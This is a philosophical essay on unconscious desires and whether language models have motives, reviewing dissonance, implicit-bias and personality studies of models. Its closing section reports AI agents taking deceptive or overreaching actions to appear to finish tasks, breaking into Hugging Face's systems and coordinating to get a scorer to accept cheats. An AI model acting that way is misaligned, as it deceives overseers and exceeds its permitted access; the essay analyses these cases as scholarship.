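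Mendelovici, in *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions*, adds that Kriegel's interpreter follows the method of Daniel Dennett, who proposed treating people as rational agents and ascribing the beliefs and desires that make sense of what they do. Applied to Victor, this method gives the result psychologists would want. The interpreter knows about every meeting, every piece of unwanted advice and every time he has felt pleased when the room went quiet. She also knows that he denies wanting power, but she can treat this as one more thing to explain. A wish for influence, together with a wish to think well of himself, makes sense of nearly all of it.

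It is hard to say what guides the interpreter. When Victor gets his way, people usually also listen to him, the timetable gets tidier and he feels useful. If the interpreter ascribes a wish for influence because the facts about his behaviour and history favour it, then those facts seem to determine what he wants without her. If the facts don't favour it, her choice is arbitrary, and an equally rational interpreter might choose differently.

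Kriegel could reply that facts about behaviour are only evidence, and don't amount to content until somebody interprets them, just as scratches on a stone aren't a message until someone could read them as one. That explains why his account needs an interpreter, but not how she decides what the content is. The Martian who knew all the physical facts couldn't tell whether someone meant rabbits or rabbit parts. The interpreter also knows what people experience, which helps with conscious thoughts, but Victor has no experience of his motive for her to use.

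She could decline to decide, which would leave the content of Victor's motive partly indeterminate. That seems acceptable, since when we say that a colleague "wants attention", we rarely know whether the colleague wants attention, praise or company, and there may be no exact answer. It is harder to accept that Victor's motive in this morning's meeting depended on the possible thoughts of someone who doesn't exist.

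### Contents that people accept as their own

Mendelovici thinks that if anyone's interpretation gives Victor's states their derived content, it is Victor's own. Her model is the way people give meaning to objects. If someone planning a robbery says "let the salt shaker stand for the getaway car", then it stands for the car, at least for that person. In *Propositional Attitudes as Self-Ascriptions*, Mendelovici argues that ascribing a content to something is always enough to make it represent that content for the person ascribing it, and that we do the same with our own minds.

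People usually do this without deciding to. When someone thinks that George is a bachelor, her conscious thought may include only a word and a vague image. But if she asked herself what she meant, she would think "an unmarried man". This disposition is enough to give her thought that fuller content, even if she never asks. With standing states, people ascribe the content to themselves as a whole, as a reader might ascribe a moral to a whole novel rather than to any particular sentence. Someone believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, even while she is thinking about lunch, because she would accept this as her own view if it came to mind.

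Desires work similarly, except that they represent something as good or rewarding. So to want power, Victor would have to be disposed to accept as his own the thought that it is good for him to have power over his colleagues. But he is not disposed to accept this thought, and he rejects it when it comes up.

Mendelovici would not see this as a mistake in her account. She thinks it should exclude contents that a person rejects, since otherwise we could deserve praise or blame for beliefs that are completely foreign to us. She allows that parts of our minds are outside our control, but says they don't represent anything. She is mainly concerned with the beliefs and desires that people ordinarily ascribe to themselves and one another, and sets aside states that we have no access to.

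But people ordinarily ascribe desires like Victor's. His colleagues might say that he loves being in charge and can't see it. We also blame people for attitudes they disown. A woman who loses a promotion to a less qualified man won't think better of her manager on learning that he would sincerely deny that women are worse at the job. Mendelovici can say that we should blame the manager for what he does, or for failing to notice it, without supposing that he has a belief he doesn't recognise. That may be right about blame, but it leaves out the belief that his colleagues seemed to refer to when they explained his behaviour.

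In the staffroom, Victor laughs at the suggestion that he wants power, but if his wife went through the last five years with him, he might say that perhaps he does. On this account, a disposition of this kind counts if it would show itself after "sufficient reflection", and Mendelovici deliberately leaves open how much is sufficient. She accepts that what someone thinks or wants can therefore be indeterminate, so there may be no fact about whether Victor wants power, even though there is one about how he behaves in meetings.

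If Victor accepts the content because his wife talks him into it, the old worry about suggestion arises. Suppose Freud had worn Elisabeth down until she was disposed to accept, whenever she thought of it, that she wanted to marry her brother-in-law. On Mendelovici's account, she would have wanted to marry him from then on, because accepting the content as hers gives it to her. It wouldn't follow that she had wanted to when her legs began to hurt. A patient's agreement with her analyst could thus create a desire without being evidence that the desire caused her symptoms.

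### Content from causes and functions

These difficulties all arise from the assumption that content comes from experience, which many philosophers reject. On tracking theories, a state gets its content from its causal or historical links to the world, such as what regularly causes it or what evolution or learning shaped it to respond to. On conceptual role theories, content depends on the state's relations to other mental states, and sometimes to the world. Neither kind of theory requires the state to be conscious, so an unconscious desire can have content in the same way as a conscious one.

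Victor's motive is easy to describe in these terms. Suppose that as a boy he discovered how much he liked getting other children to do what he said, and that he developed a state which makes him look for chances to influence people until he succeeds. A tracking theorist could say that this state is a motive for influence because it developed to bring about influence. A conceptual role theorist could point out how it combines with his beliefs. For example, if he comes to think that the head listens to one committee more than another, he moves towards that committee. On either view, his sincere denial is just a false belief about himself and does not change what his motive is for.

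Defenders of phenomenal intentionality reply that causes and functions can't produce content, an argument Woodward sets out in a discussion of Mendelovici's work. They argue that theories that appeal only to roles within the mind fail to give our thoughts the determinate content they have. Theories that add causal links to the world often predict the wrong content. Experiences of red, for instance, respond to the way surfaces reflect light, but people looking at a tomato seem to see a simple colour rather than a way of reflecting light. Behind both objections is the suspicion that causal relations alone can't make one state be about another, just as being caused by fire doesn't make smoke a thought about fire.

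The reply has some force against causal theories of conscious thought, but much less against a causal theory of Victor's motive. The argument about colour works because we can compare what an experience responds to with how things look to the person having it. An unfelt motive doesn't make anything look any way to Victor, so there is no appearance for the causal facts to conflict with. We also have no reason to insist that the motive's content is perfectly determinate. Mendelovici herself says that we have strong evidence of determinacy only for the contents we are immediately aware of. If indeterminacy is acceptable in derived content, it is hard to see why it should rule out content that comes from causes and functions.

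No experiment will remove the general suspicion, but phenomenal theorists face a similar question. Walter Ott has argued that most of them don't adequately explain how experience could be about the world outside the mind either. One could also hold that phenomenal theorists are right about conscious thoughts and wrong about other mental states. Martin Davies suggested in 1995 that there may be more than one kind of intentionality, and that the kind Searle had in mind depends on consciousness while other kinds that cognitive scientists use do not. On this view, Victor's motive could be for power, though not in the way that a conscious wish is.

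Much of the indeterminacy that matters to psychologists is also easier to reduce than Quine's. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are undetached rabbit parts, so nothing a person does will show which of them she has in mind. Influence and deference, however, can occur separately. A researcher could offer Victor a choice between a post in which everyone treats him with respect but ignores his advice, and one in which he drafts the rules and nobody knows it. If he repeatedly chose to draft the rules, and lost interest when he learned that nobody would follow them, a motive for influence would explain his choices better than a motive for respect. A philosopher could still invent other contents that fit his choices equally well, as Kripke did with "plus".

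## Human tests of motivation applied to language models

An experiment that offered Victor a choice between influence and respect would test what he does as well as what he says about himself. Psychologists have begun to study large language models in a similar way. A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Companies that build chatbots usually train their models further to give helpful and acceptable answers. Models can fill in questionnaires, make choices and write stories, so researchers can easily give them tests designed for people, but the results are harder to interpret.

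### Essays about Vladimir Putin

People who agree to write an essay against their own opinion often move towards the view they have defended. They move more if they think they chose to write it, and little or not at all if someone made them. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when they have done something that conflicts with what they think, and changing their minds removes the discomfort. They often do this without realising it, so a wish to be consistent may be an unconscious motive.

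In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o. In 150 separate conversations, they had it write an essay for Vladimir Putin, against him, or about a topic in statistics. They then told it that the next task was unrelated, and that it should ignore the essay and give its true view of Putin. It rated him on four questions, including how good a leader he was. Ratings were much higher after favourable essays than after neutral ones (d = 2.16), and much lower after critical essays (d = 1.80).

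A second experiment, with 900 conversations, varied whether the model had a choice. In half of them, the researchers told GPT-4o that it could freely choose which essay to write, but that one kind would be more useful to them. In the other half, they simply demanded one. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations, with zero as the overall average:

| Essay | Demanded | "Freely chosen" |
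|---|---|---|
| In favour of Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Neutral | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The shifts in both directions, measured from the neutral essays, were about a third larger when the model supposedly had a choice. The researchers wondered whether it had written better essays in that condition and been swayed by them, so they had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays. Taking these ratings into account hardly changed the result.

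It is misleading to judge these effects by the standards of human research, as Lehr and colleagues do when they call them enormous. The effect size d depends on how much scores vary within each group. In a human experiment, scores vary because people disagree about Putin. Here, all the scores came from one model answering the same questions repeatedly, which is more like interviewing one person 900 times and wiping her memory after each interview. Her answers would probably vary very little, so even a small shift would give a large d.

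Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has a functional counterpart of a human self and the beginnings of a humanlike drive towards consistency. They also say that the results do not indicate consciousness or free will in any form, and that the model is most likely mimicking people. If it is, it may not have the drive, because a model trained on text by people who want to be consistent could learn to write consistently without wanting to.

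Most of the shift also occurred when the model was given no choice, which is unusual in people. The researchers suggest that this portion of the shift may come from the model's context window, the text it can draw on when it produces the next word. A page of praise for Putin makes further praise more likely.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, argue that the whole effect can be explained without a self. They reran the first experiment three times, and in some conversations they supplied the essay themselves. The model's ratings shifted towards the essay whether or not the model had written it. A person who is handed an essay lacks the reason for unease that she might have if she had written it herself.

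This weakens the first experiment considerably, but it doesn't explain the second, because Cummins and colleagues did not vary the offer of a choice. They correctly point out that everything a model produces depends on its context window, but this doesn't explain why an offer of choice should matter, just as the fact that neurons cause all human behaviour doesn't explain dissonance. Their better argument is that arbitrary changes in wording can alter a model's output dramatically. The two sets of instructions differed in more than the offer of a choice, since one was a polite request with a reason and the other a blunt demand.

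A simpler explanation for any effect of the offer is that people who volunteer to praise a politician are more likely to admire him than people who are ordered to. A model that has learned to continue text the way people do could therefore rate him more favorably after a free choice, without any pressure to make its opinions fit its actions.

In *Reply to Cummins et al*, the original researchers (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) answered that they had never claimed the model was sentient, and that new data invalidated their critics' evidence. A good test would combine the two designs by varying both whether the model is offered a choice and who writes the essay. If offering a choice made the shift larger even when the user supplied the essay, the increase would be hard to attribute to consistency with the model's own actions.

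Even a perfect match with human dissonance would not show an unconscious desire, because GPT-4o stated its new rating of Putin openly, as a person would. At most, it resembled Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers in failing to account for an influence, in this case one that the researchers had told it to ignore.

### When answers and behaviour disagree

McClelland's case for two kinds of motive began with a mismatch between how people described themselves and the stories they wrote. Language models show mismatches that look similar.

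Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, began with GPT-4, which appeared almost free of prejudice on standard tests. For instance, when a question gave too little information to decide between people from different groups, it correctly said so 98 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave eight models a test based on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words at speed. They asked each model to write one of two labels, such as "boy" or "girl", after each word in a list.

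The score for this example is

bias = (share of "girl" words that are humanities) + (share of "boy" words that are sciences) − 1.

The bias score is 1 if the model follows the stereotype completely and 0 if it shows no preference. In one typical answer, GPT-4 put "girl" after five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" after five sciences and two humanities subjects, which gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. When it had to put "black" or "white" after pleasant and unpleasant words, GPT-4 put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant words. Across the eight models, the researchers found bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested.

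They also tested decisions. For example, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then recommended one for a post as an executive and the other as a secretary. It was more likely to recommend the White candidate for the executive post. So the stereotypes appeared in decisions as well as word lists, though the biases in decisions were weaker.

Bai and colleagues say they do not intend to anthropomorphise the models or draw conclusions about the mechanism. This caution seems right, because the human test limits deliberation by making people hurry, while the models were under no time pressure and gave the biased answers in plain text. "Implicit" here means only that the researchers did not ask about prejudice directly. Companies train their models to answer direct questions about race carefully, but that training may not have covered requests to label words.

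An association is also not a motive. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that much simpler programs, which represent words by how often they occur together, show associations like those in the human test. Such a program can place "girl" near "arts" because the words often appear together, without wanting girls to study art.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour more directly. Twelve models answered questionnaires on personality and self-control, then did tasks adapted from psychology. One task measured willingness to take risks by having the model decide how many cards to turn over when some would lose it points. In another, the model answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion, to test whether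 it would change its answer to agree.

Only about 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent went in the same direction as in people, when chance would give 50 per cent. Larger models tended to match the human direction more often, at 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 82 per cent for the largest Qwen model, but only that Qwen model was clearly above chance.

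These numbers are less damning than they seem. Research on human traits compares different people, whereas Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, testing whether it took more risks under the settings in which it described itself as more outgoing. They also found that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant makes its questionnaire answers much steadier. If a model describes itself in nearly the same way every time, its answers contain little variation that could predict its behaviour.

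Their experiment with personas avoids this problem. Models told to be agreeable described themselves as much more agreeable, but they were no more likely to give in to the user's opinion about the dilemma, as more agreeable models ought to be.

This looks like a self-attributed motive that doesn't guide behaviour, but it doesn't show that the models also have implicit motives. McClelland had a second measure, the stories, which predicted some behaviour that questionnaires did not. Han and colleagues found that one measure predicts behaviour badly, which could be because something hidden guides the behaviour, or because nothing stable enough to call a motive guides it. Some evidence suggests instability. Han and colleagues cite work in which models' survey answers differ from what they write in open-ended responses, and in which their apparent cultural values change with the format of the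 question. Lehr and colleagues noticed in pilot studies that GPT-4o's opinion of Putin seemed to vary from day to day and between accounts.

### What models can report

Mahzarin Banaji, a psychologist who helped develop the Implicit Association Test and worked on the Putin experiments, thinks that models, like people, may have two layers. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs*, she describes one that is "publicly expressible, consciously reportable" and a less accessible implicit system beneath it. If she is right, models have a counterpart to the difference between desires that people can report and those they can't.

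The word associations are weak evidence for this, because models can report them. *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes asking ChatGPT a follow-up question after it has made stereotyped associations, and ChatGPT immediately points out the bias. But this isn't good evidence of self-knowledge either, because the list is by then part of the conversation, and the model could find the bias in it as easily as in someone else's list. Victor might likewise see a concern with power in his own stories if he reread them, even if he had never felt it.

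*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) uses this kind of follow-up as its method. It measures a model's associations indirectly, then has the model reflect on them. Both measures therefore concern the same social groups, which avoids the mismatch of topics that complicates comparisons between picture stories and questionnaires. A better test of self-knowledge would be to ask the model in a fresh conversation to predict its associations before it makes any, as Hahn and colleagues did with people.

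Asking a model directly about its inner life is even less informative. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, asked three small models to what extent they had minds, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average answer was 2.17. It rose to 4.77 when the researchers cancelled the effects of safety training inside the models, and to 7.04 when they altered the models' internal activity to make them agree that they were conscious.

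The same changes also raised the models' ratings of almost everything else that isn't human. Ratings of technological artefacts went from 1.88 to 3.66 and then to 6.82. If safety training had only been suppressing the models' honest answers about themselves, it is hard to see why changing it would also make them attribute more mind to gadgets. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether models are conscious, and their results give no reason to trust the models' answers either way.

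Ruth's sincere denial that she wants to beat Daniel is at least some evidence about which of her motives she can access, but a model's denial that it wants anything may show only how its makers trained it to answer. To find a state that a model has but cannot report, researchers would need to identify the state from the model's internal activity, show that it affects the model's behavior, and show that the model fails to report it even though its training left it free to do so.

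### Picture stories by models

A few researchers have used picture stories, hoping to get around trained answers. *AI Through the Human Lens* (2025) argues that the Thematic Apperception Test suits language models because its pictures are not widely available online, so a model is less likely to repeat memorised material. *GenPT* (2026) gives models eight pictures to write about, ten inkblots and twenty unfinished sentences as an alternative to questionnaires.

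Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues (2026), in *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests*, tested 15 models that can interpret images, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote stories about seven of the original pictures, with three wordings of the instructions and three repetitions of each, for 63 stories per model. Every story came from a new conversation, so no story could influence the next. The researchers checked other models' scoring against human experts' ratings of 90 stories, then used those models to score the stories.

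The researchers scored the models' stories on a clinical scale with eight dimensions, not for achievement, power or affiliation. The dimensions include how complex the characters are, how well the story explains people's behavior, and how it handles aggression. The models did very well at understanding relationships and poorly on aggression, and larger and newer models scored higher.

A high score on such a scale may show only that a model writes good stories. A novelist can portray a subtle marriage without having had one, and newer models are better writers. The low scores for aggression could also come from training to avoid violent material. Dzega and colleagues had to drop two of the experts' stories, about physical intimacy and potential violence, because some models declined to rate them. They also raise the possibility that a model infers from the instructions that it is taking a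 psychological test and adjusts its answers.

### Why human tests do not transfer easily

Many of these tests are described in the text models are trained on. Psychologists have written about dissonance since the 1950s, and Lehr and colleagues used instructions typical of human experiments. Bai and colleagues took their stereotypes from human tests whose materials are online. When a model reproduces a famous result, it may be repeating a pattern described many times in its training text. This can't explain everything, since Han and colleagues' models mostly failed to show the human pattern. But it makes a model's humanlike result weaker evidence than the same result from a person who had never heard of the experiment. Using unfamiliar pictures doesn't solve the problem, because the training text still includes countless stories about ambition, friendship and revenge. Researchers could reduce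 the problem by testing models on new designs before anyone publishes the human results.

Priming experiments are also hard to apply to language models. Bargh's students came to the laboratory with plans, worries and memories, and the word "succeed" was a small part of what was on their minds. A model has what it learned in training, but its only input is the prompt, so there are no surroundings in which a cue could go unnoticed. If "succeed" is in the prompt, the model produces its answer partly from that word, and there is no equivalent of flashing it too briefly to see. We would therefore expect any added text to change the answer, whether or not it activates a goal.

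Researchers could still look for the other signs of a goal that Bargh looked for. They might put several pages of unrelated text between the cue and the task to see whether the effect grows, as it did over his five-minute delay, or interrupt the model and let it choose what to do next. The results would be evidence about how the model pursues outcomes, but they would not show that it does so without awareness, because the contrast between pursuing a goal with and without awareness depends on the model being aware of something.

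The scoring rules for picture stories raise the hardest problem, because researchers derived them by arousing motives in people. Atkinson and McClelland knew which participants were hungry without reading their stories. Nobody has a similar way to know that a model has a strong need to achieve. A researcher could tell a model that it has just failed an important test, and the characters in its stories might then long to do better, but this would show only that it can write a story to suit the instructions. She could instead train it to win games and see whether its stories changed, but the training might change the subjects it writes about most without giving it a motive. She would need other evidence of the motive before she could use the stories to measure it.

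## Whether the human cases support attributing desires to AI

Even if tests designed for people can't tell us whether a language model has motives, someone might argue from human psychology in a different way. People seem to want some things without feeling that they want them, so perhaps a computer that feels nothing can want things too. The argument would go like this:

1. Humans have desires that they do not experience.
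2. These states are desires because of their role in guiding behaviour.
3. Some AI systems have states with the same role.
4. So those systems have desires, whether or not they are conscious.

The conclusion follows only if having the right role is enough to make a state a desire. If a desire must also belong to a being that has experiences, an AI system could have a state with the right role and still not want anything.

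### What philosophers have argued

Philosophers who defend AI desires usually start from theories of desire, not from unconscious desires in humans. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) asks under what conditions things could go well or badly for an AI system. It concentrates on language agents, which connect a language model to files recording the agent's observations, goals and plans. Its main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met and invited every resident, asked what they would like to do, and used their answers in its plans.

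Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply several theories of desire to this agent. If desires are dispositions to act, the agent seems to have one, since it did what would bring about a party if its beliefs were true. If having a desire means behaving in a way that makes sense given that desire, the agent has one, because its conversations have little in common apart from the party. And if a desire is an internal representation that causes the right behaviour, a sentence about the party in the agent's memory did that. They conclude that language agents can have desires on most theories, but accept that they can't on a theory that ties desire to pleasure, if the agents can't be conscious.

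Their argument therefore doesn't use the first premise, and they don't rely on priming experiments or picture stories. They do quote Schroeder's remark that, on the standard theory, a desire is a desire whether or not it is "part of consciousness", but this is a consequence of the theory, not an experimental finding.

Goldstein has also written with Harvey Lederman about what ChatGPT wants. In a comment on the blog pauldfr, Goldstein compares desires to tectonic plates, which geologists believe in because the best explanation of the geological data includes them. He thinks a system has desires if the best theory of its behaviour includes them, even if nothing inside the system has a matching structure. He assigns desires to each conversation separately, so he treats a model that seems to want different things in different conversations as several agents rather than one confused agent.

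Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, set a higher standard, asking whether models have both internal representations and robust dispositions to act. They argue that models meet the main conditions for having representations, but find the evidence on dispositions "not decisive".

Patrick Butlin puts more weight on how a system learned. In supervised learning, a system learns to match outputs that its trainers have marked as correct. In reinforcement learning, it learns from rewards that depend on what it does. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), Butlin argues that only reinforcement learning produces agents, because only it is sensitive to what outputs are useful for. In an abstract on PhilPeople, he also doubts Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's conclusion. He finds it "not obvious" that language agents are agents at all, since they choose what to do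 by querying a language model.

Others make weaker claims. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) holds that attributing beliefs and desires to language models requires relatively little, and recommends more caution about attributing consciousness. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, says that models have "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-desire if we can interpret it, from its behaviour, as having the desire. Chalmers leaves open whether this amounts to really wanting anything.

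None of these arguments depends on a human example, but one could still help answer the objection that wanting something requires feeling a desire for it.

### Unfelt desires and beings that feel nothing

If Leah, the student who read achievement words, wanted to do well without feeling that desire, then people don't feel all their active desires. It could still be true that only beings with experiences have desires, because Leah does have experiences. She sees the puzzle, gets bored with it, and would be pleased to hear that she had come top. Everyone else who has taken part in these experiments has experiences too, so we can't learn from the results whether a being that never experiences anything could want something.

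Even if people have desires they don't feel, it doesn't follow that a being that feels nothing can have desires. An unfelt desire may be a desire only because of the conscious life around it, just as a silence in a piece of music is a rest only because of the notes around it. The comparison illustrates this possibility but doesn't show that desires work this way.

Some philosophers accept unfelt mental states while still tying the mind to consciousness. In *The mental lives of zombies* (2012), Smithies asks whether there could be a "cognitive zombie", a creature that can think but has no capacity for consciousness. Searle says no, because he thinks a state can be about something only through its connection with consciousness. Smithies rejects this reason on empirical grounds, but argues that thinking depends on rationality, which depends on consciousness. So he can allow that Leah has unconscious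 states that represent things, while denying that a zombie could think.

Raleigh, in *Book Symposium*, wonders whether this position is stable. If we accept unconscious representations because our best scientific theories need them, perhaps we should ascribe rationality to zombies for the same reason. One could extend the argument to desires. If a psychologist may say that Leah has an unfelt goal because it explains why she went back to the puzzle, perhaps an engineer may say the same about an AI agent that goes back to a task.

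Psychologists often mention feelings when they explain unfelt goals. Custers and Aarts trace primed goals to learned positive feelings, and McClelland's followers trace implicit motives to pleasure. Even if these theories are right, they don't describe goals in beings that have never enjoyed anything. But they also don't show that the earlier pleasure had to be conscious for the goal to form.

The human evidence would give even less support for attributing desires to AI if unconscious states are not really desires. In *The Limits of the Doxastic*, Crane and Farkas (2022) question the assumption that the unconscious mind is structured into the beliefs and desires we use to explain behaviour. If they are right, "wanting to do well" may be a convenient summary of something in Leah that doesn't have that structure.

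Someone who attributes desires to AI could object that requiring some experience is arbitrary if the experience can be unrelated to the desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a similar point about wellbeing. They imagine a zombie that behaves exactly like a human, then give it a single, unchanging experience of a plain white visual field. It would be odd if the zombie's achievements began to benefit it because of this experience. It seems equally odd to say that the zombie wanted nothing when it planned a party yesterday, but wants things today because it sees white.

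This is a good objection to the view that a being needs some experience, of any kind, to have desires. It doesn't affect the view that each desire depends on related experiences, such as pleasure at the thought of what one wants. It also leaves open whether an unfeeling system would benefit from getting what it wants. In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit replies that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini haven't shown that a being could have wellbeing without consciousness. One could agree with him and still think that the zombie has desires.

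### The dependence objection

The second premise is that unfelt states are desires because they guide behaviour. According to the dependence objection, they are desires at least partly because they belong to someone conscious.

If Ruth has an unfelt wish to beat Daniel, one of its effects is that she feels cheerful when he loses a donor. An AI agent could work late and find new donors when the old ones stop answering, but if it has no experiences, it couldn't feel cheerful. Whatever state produced its behavior would have only part of the role that Ruth's wish has.

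A functionalist, who thinks mental states are defined by what they do, can reply that the missing part isn't essential. Ruth's wish would still explain her late evenings if she never felt pleased or disappointed about the results. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that someone could act purely from duty, without pleasure, and still want to do the right thing. They also suggest that we could know that aliens who contacted us had beliefs and desires before we knew whether those aliens were conscious.

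Neither example seems decisive. A person who acts from duty without pleasure may still feel bad at the thought of failing, and she is conscious in any case. Even if we can recognise the aliens' desires without first checking whether they are conscious, it doesn't follow that desires can exist without consciousness. Similarly, we can know that there is water in a lake without knowing whether there is hydrogen in it, even though water can't exist without hydrogen.

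The functionalist has a better argument if she asks that human and AI cases be treated alike. If an agent's goal merely acts like a desire because the agent doesn't feel it, then Leah's goal should also count as merely acting like a desire, since she doesn't feel hers either. Anyone who wants to reject this conclusion has to find a relevant difference between the two cases. A hedonist has one, since Leah's goal might dispose her to feel pleasure when she thinks about a high score. Someone who has no theory of how desire depends on feeling would have more trouble finding one.

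There may also be no sharp line between having a desire and lacking one. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that to believe something is to have a set of dispositions to act, think and feel in certain ways, and that a being with only some of them is a borderline case of believing it. If desire is similar, an agent that behaves in the right ways but feels nothing might be a borderline case of wanting.

### Content without experience

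Dependence could also concern what a desire is *for*. Philosophers who think all content comes from experience give different accounts of how an unfelt state could have any, and these have different implications for AI:

| Where content comes from | A person's unfelt motive | A system with no experience |
|---|---|---|
| Only experiences have content | No content | No content |
| A disposition to produce conscious states (Searle) | Content, if it could become conscious | No content |
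| What the subject would accept as her own (Mendelovici) | Content, if she would accept it | No content of its own |
| What an ideal interpreter would ascribe (Kriegel) | Content | Possibly content |
| Causes and functions, not experience | Content | Possibly content |

The second and third accounts can allow Victor a motive for power and still exclude an AI system. On Searle's account, the system has no disposition to produce conscious thoughts. On Mendelovici's, there is nobody to consciously accept a content. A user could decide that some state in the system stands for winning, but it would do so only for that user, like the salt shaker that stands for a getaway car.

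Kriegel's account is different because only the interpreter has to be conscious, not the system being interpreted. The interpreter could read the Smallville agent's memory, watch its conversations and conclude that it wants to hold a party. So someone could believe that all content ultimately comes from consciousness and still accept that a system without consciousness can have desires.

DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that if having a mind means being interpretable as having one, we ascribe too many mental states, including desires, to AI systems. By the same standard, we could interpret a thermometer as wanting to tell us the temperature. Dennett answers that such an interpretation counts only if it explains the thing better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact does.

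A marionette is a harder case, because it can behave exactly as if it wanted something. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini exclude it because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain that movement. This test could exclude language agents too. If the language model works out what someone planning a party would do next, and the agent then does it, the model looks rather like a puppeteer. They could answer that the model is part of the agent, since they compare it to the agent's cerebral cortex. That seems right if the model and the files together make up the agent, but then the question is whether this larger system wants the party or only predicts what someone who wanted it would do.

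Another possible source of content is the language itself. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the idea that even new text from a model can inherit its meaning from the human text it learned from. The sentence in the agent's memory could then be about a party because English speakers use those words that way. But a diary can also contain a sentence that means someone wants a party without the diary itself wanting one. The agent's sentence differs from the diary's because it causes the agent to send invitations, so the explanation again depends on the sentence's role.

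Lederman and Mahowald also see a difficulty for this idea. Models can use new names for new things, and no earlier human use could have given those names their reference. If a model had its own beliefs and intentions, that could explain these cases, but the cases alone don't show that it has any.

Sam Coleman thinks that content depends on mental qualities, but that these can exist unconsciously. If so, a system that is never conscious could have states with content, provided it had the right qualities. It is hard to see how anyone could check whether a computer has them.

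### What current agents do

Even a functionalist should want more evidence than one successful party before accepting the third premise. We can look for four things that desires usually do. They keep a person working towards an outcome, let her switch methods, affect how she weighs outcomes against each other, and change as she learns from rewards.

Recent AI agents are persistent. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes agents that routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks or appear to complete them. If an agent settles for appearing to finish a job, it may be pursuing a good score rather than the job itself. METR was not aware of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios, so these goals seem to concern the current task, more like a student's wish to pass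 an exam than Victor's lasting motive.

An incident in July 2026 shows AI agents using flexible means. Agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their finding that the agents coordinated for days to get the scoring program to accept cheats.

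OpenAI had reported that the agents were trying to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The two explanations predict different behaviour, since an agent that only wanted the solutions should lose interest in the scorer once it had them. But both could be true, because stealing answers and understanding the scorer are both ways to get a high score.

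The agents didn't all do the same thing. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes a passage in which one agent refused to take part and called another's actions malicious. If these agents had desires, we shouldn't look for a single desire of "the model". This fits Goldstein's suggestion that separate conversations are separate agents. An explanation of what most of the agents did may also be wrong about any particular one.

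METR can talk about "motives" here without settling whether agents have desires. To prevent another break-in, a company needs to know what its agents tend to pursue and how training gave them those tendencies. Attributing quasi-desires to the agents would serve this purpose as well as attributing real ones.

There is less evidence that agents make stable trade-offs. A welfare assessment that the AI company Anthropic published with its Claude 4 models found consistent preferences across several kinds of experiment, including avoiding harmful tasks and choosing creative or philosophical ones (quoted in Daily Nous, 2025). *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compared models' stated preferences with their behaviour. The two agreed in some models, and more in some conditions than in others, but in one experiment the models' responses were generally inconsistent when the researchers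 varied the set-up.

People's preferences also shift with wording, so a model could have desires despite some inconsistency. However, if a model chooses poetry over spreadsheets when asked in one format and spreadsheets over poetry when asked in another, the format explains its choice better than a liking for poetry does. This is a problem for Goldstein and Lederman's view too, because the best theory of the model's behaviour might then refer to formats rather than desires.

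Learning from reward is harder to assess because companies train models this way, but the models usually stop learning from reward once they are in use. On Butlin's account, training that made a system sensitive to the value of its outputs may be enough to make it an agent. On Schroeder's theory, a state is a desire because it drives reward learning, so a model that no longer learns this way may have no desires while people use it. This might count against his theory, since it would be strange if a model that spends days pursuing a score had no desires.

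A system that fills all four roles may still not have desires. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, learned partly from winning and losing, and could give up stones in one part of the board to gain more elsewhere. Yet the talk *Desire homuncularism* uses it as an example of a system that intuitively doesn't "really care". The talk draws on Dennett and Terrence Deacon to develop the view that complex desires must be built out of simpler ones, and that AlphaGo and perhaps current language models lack this structure.

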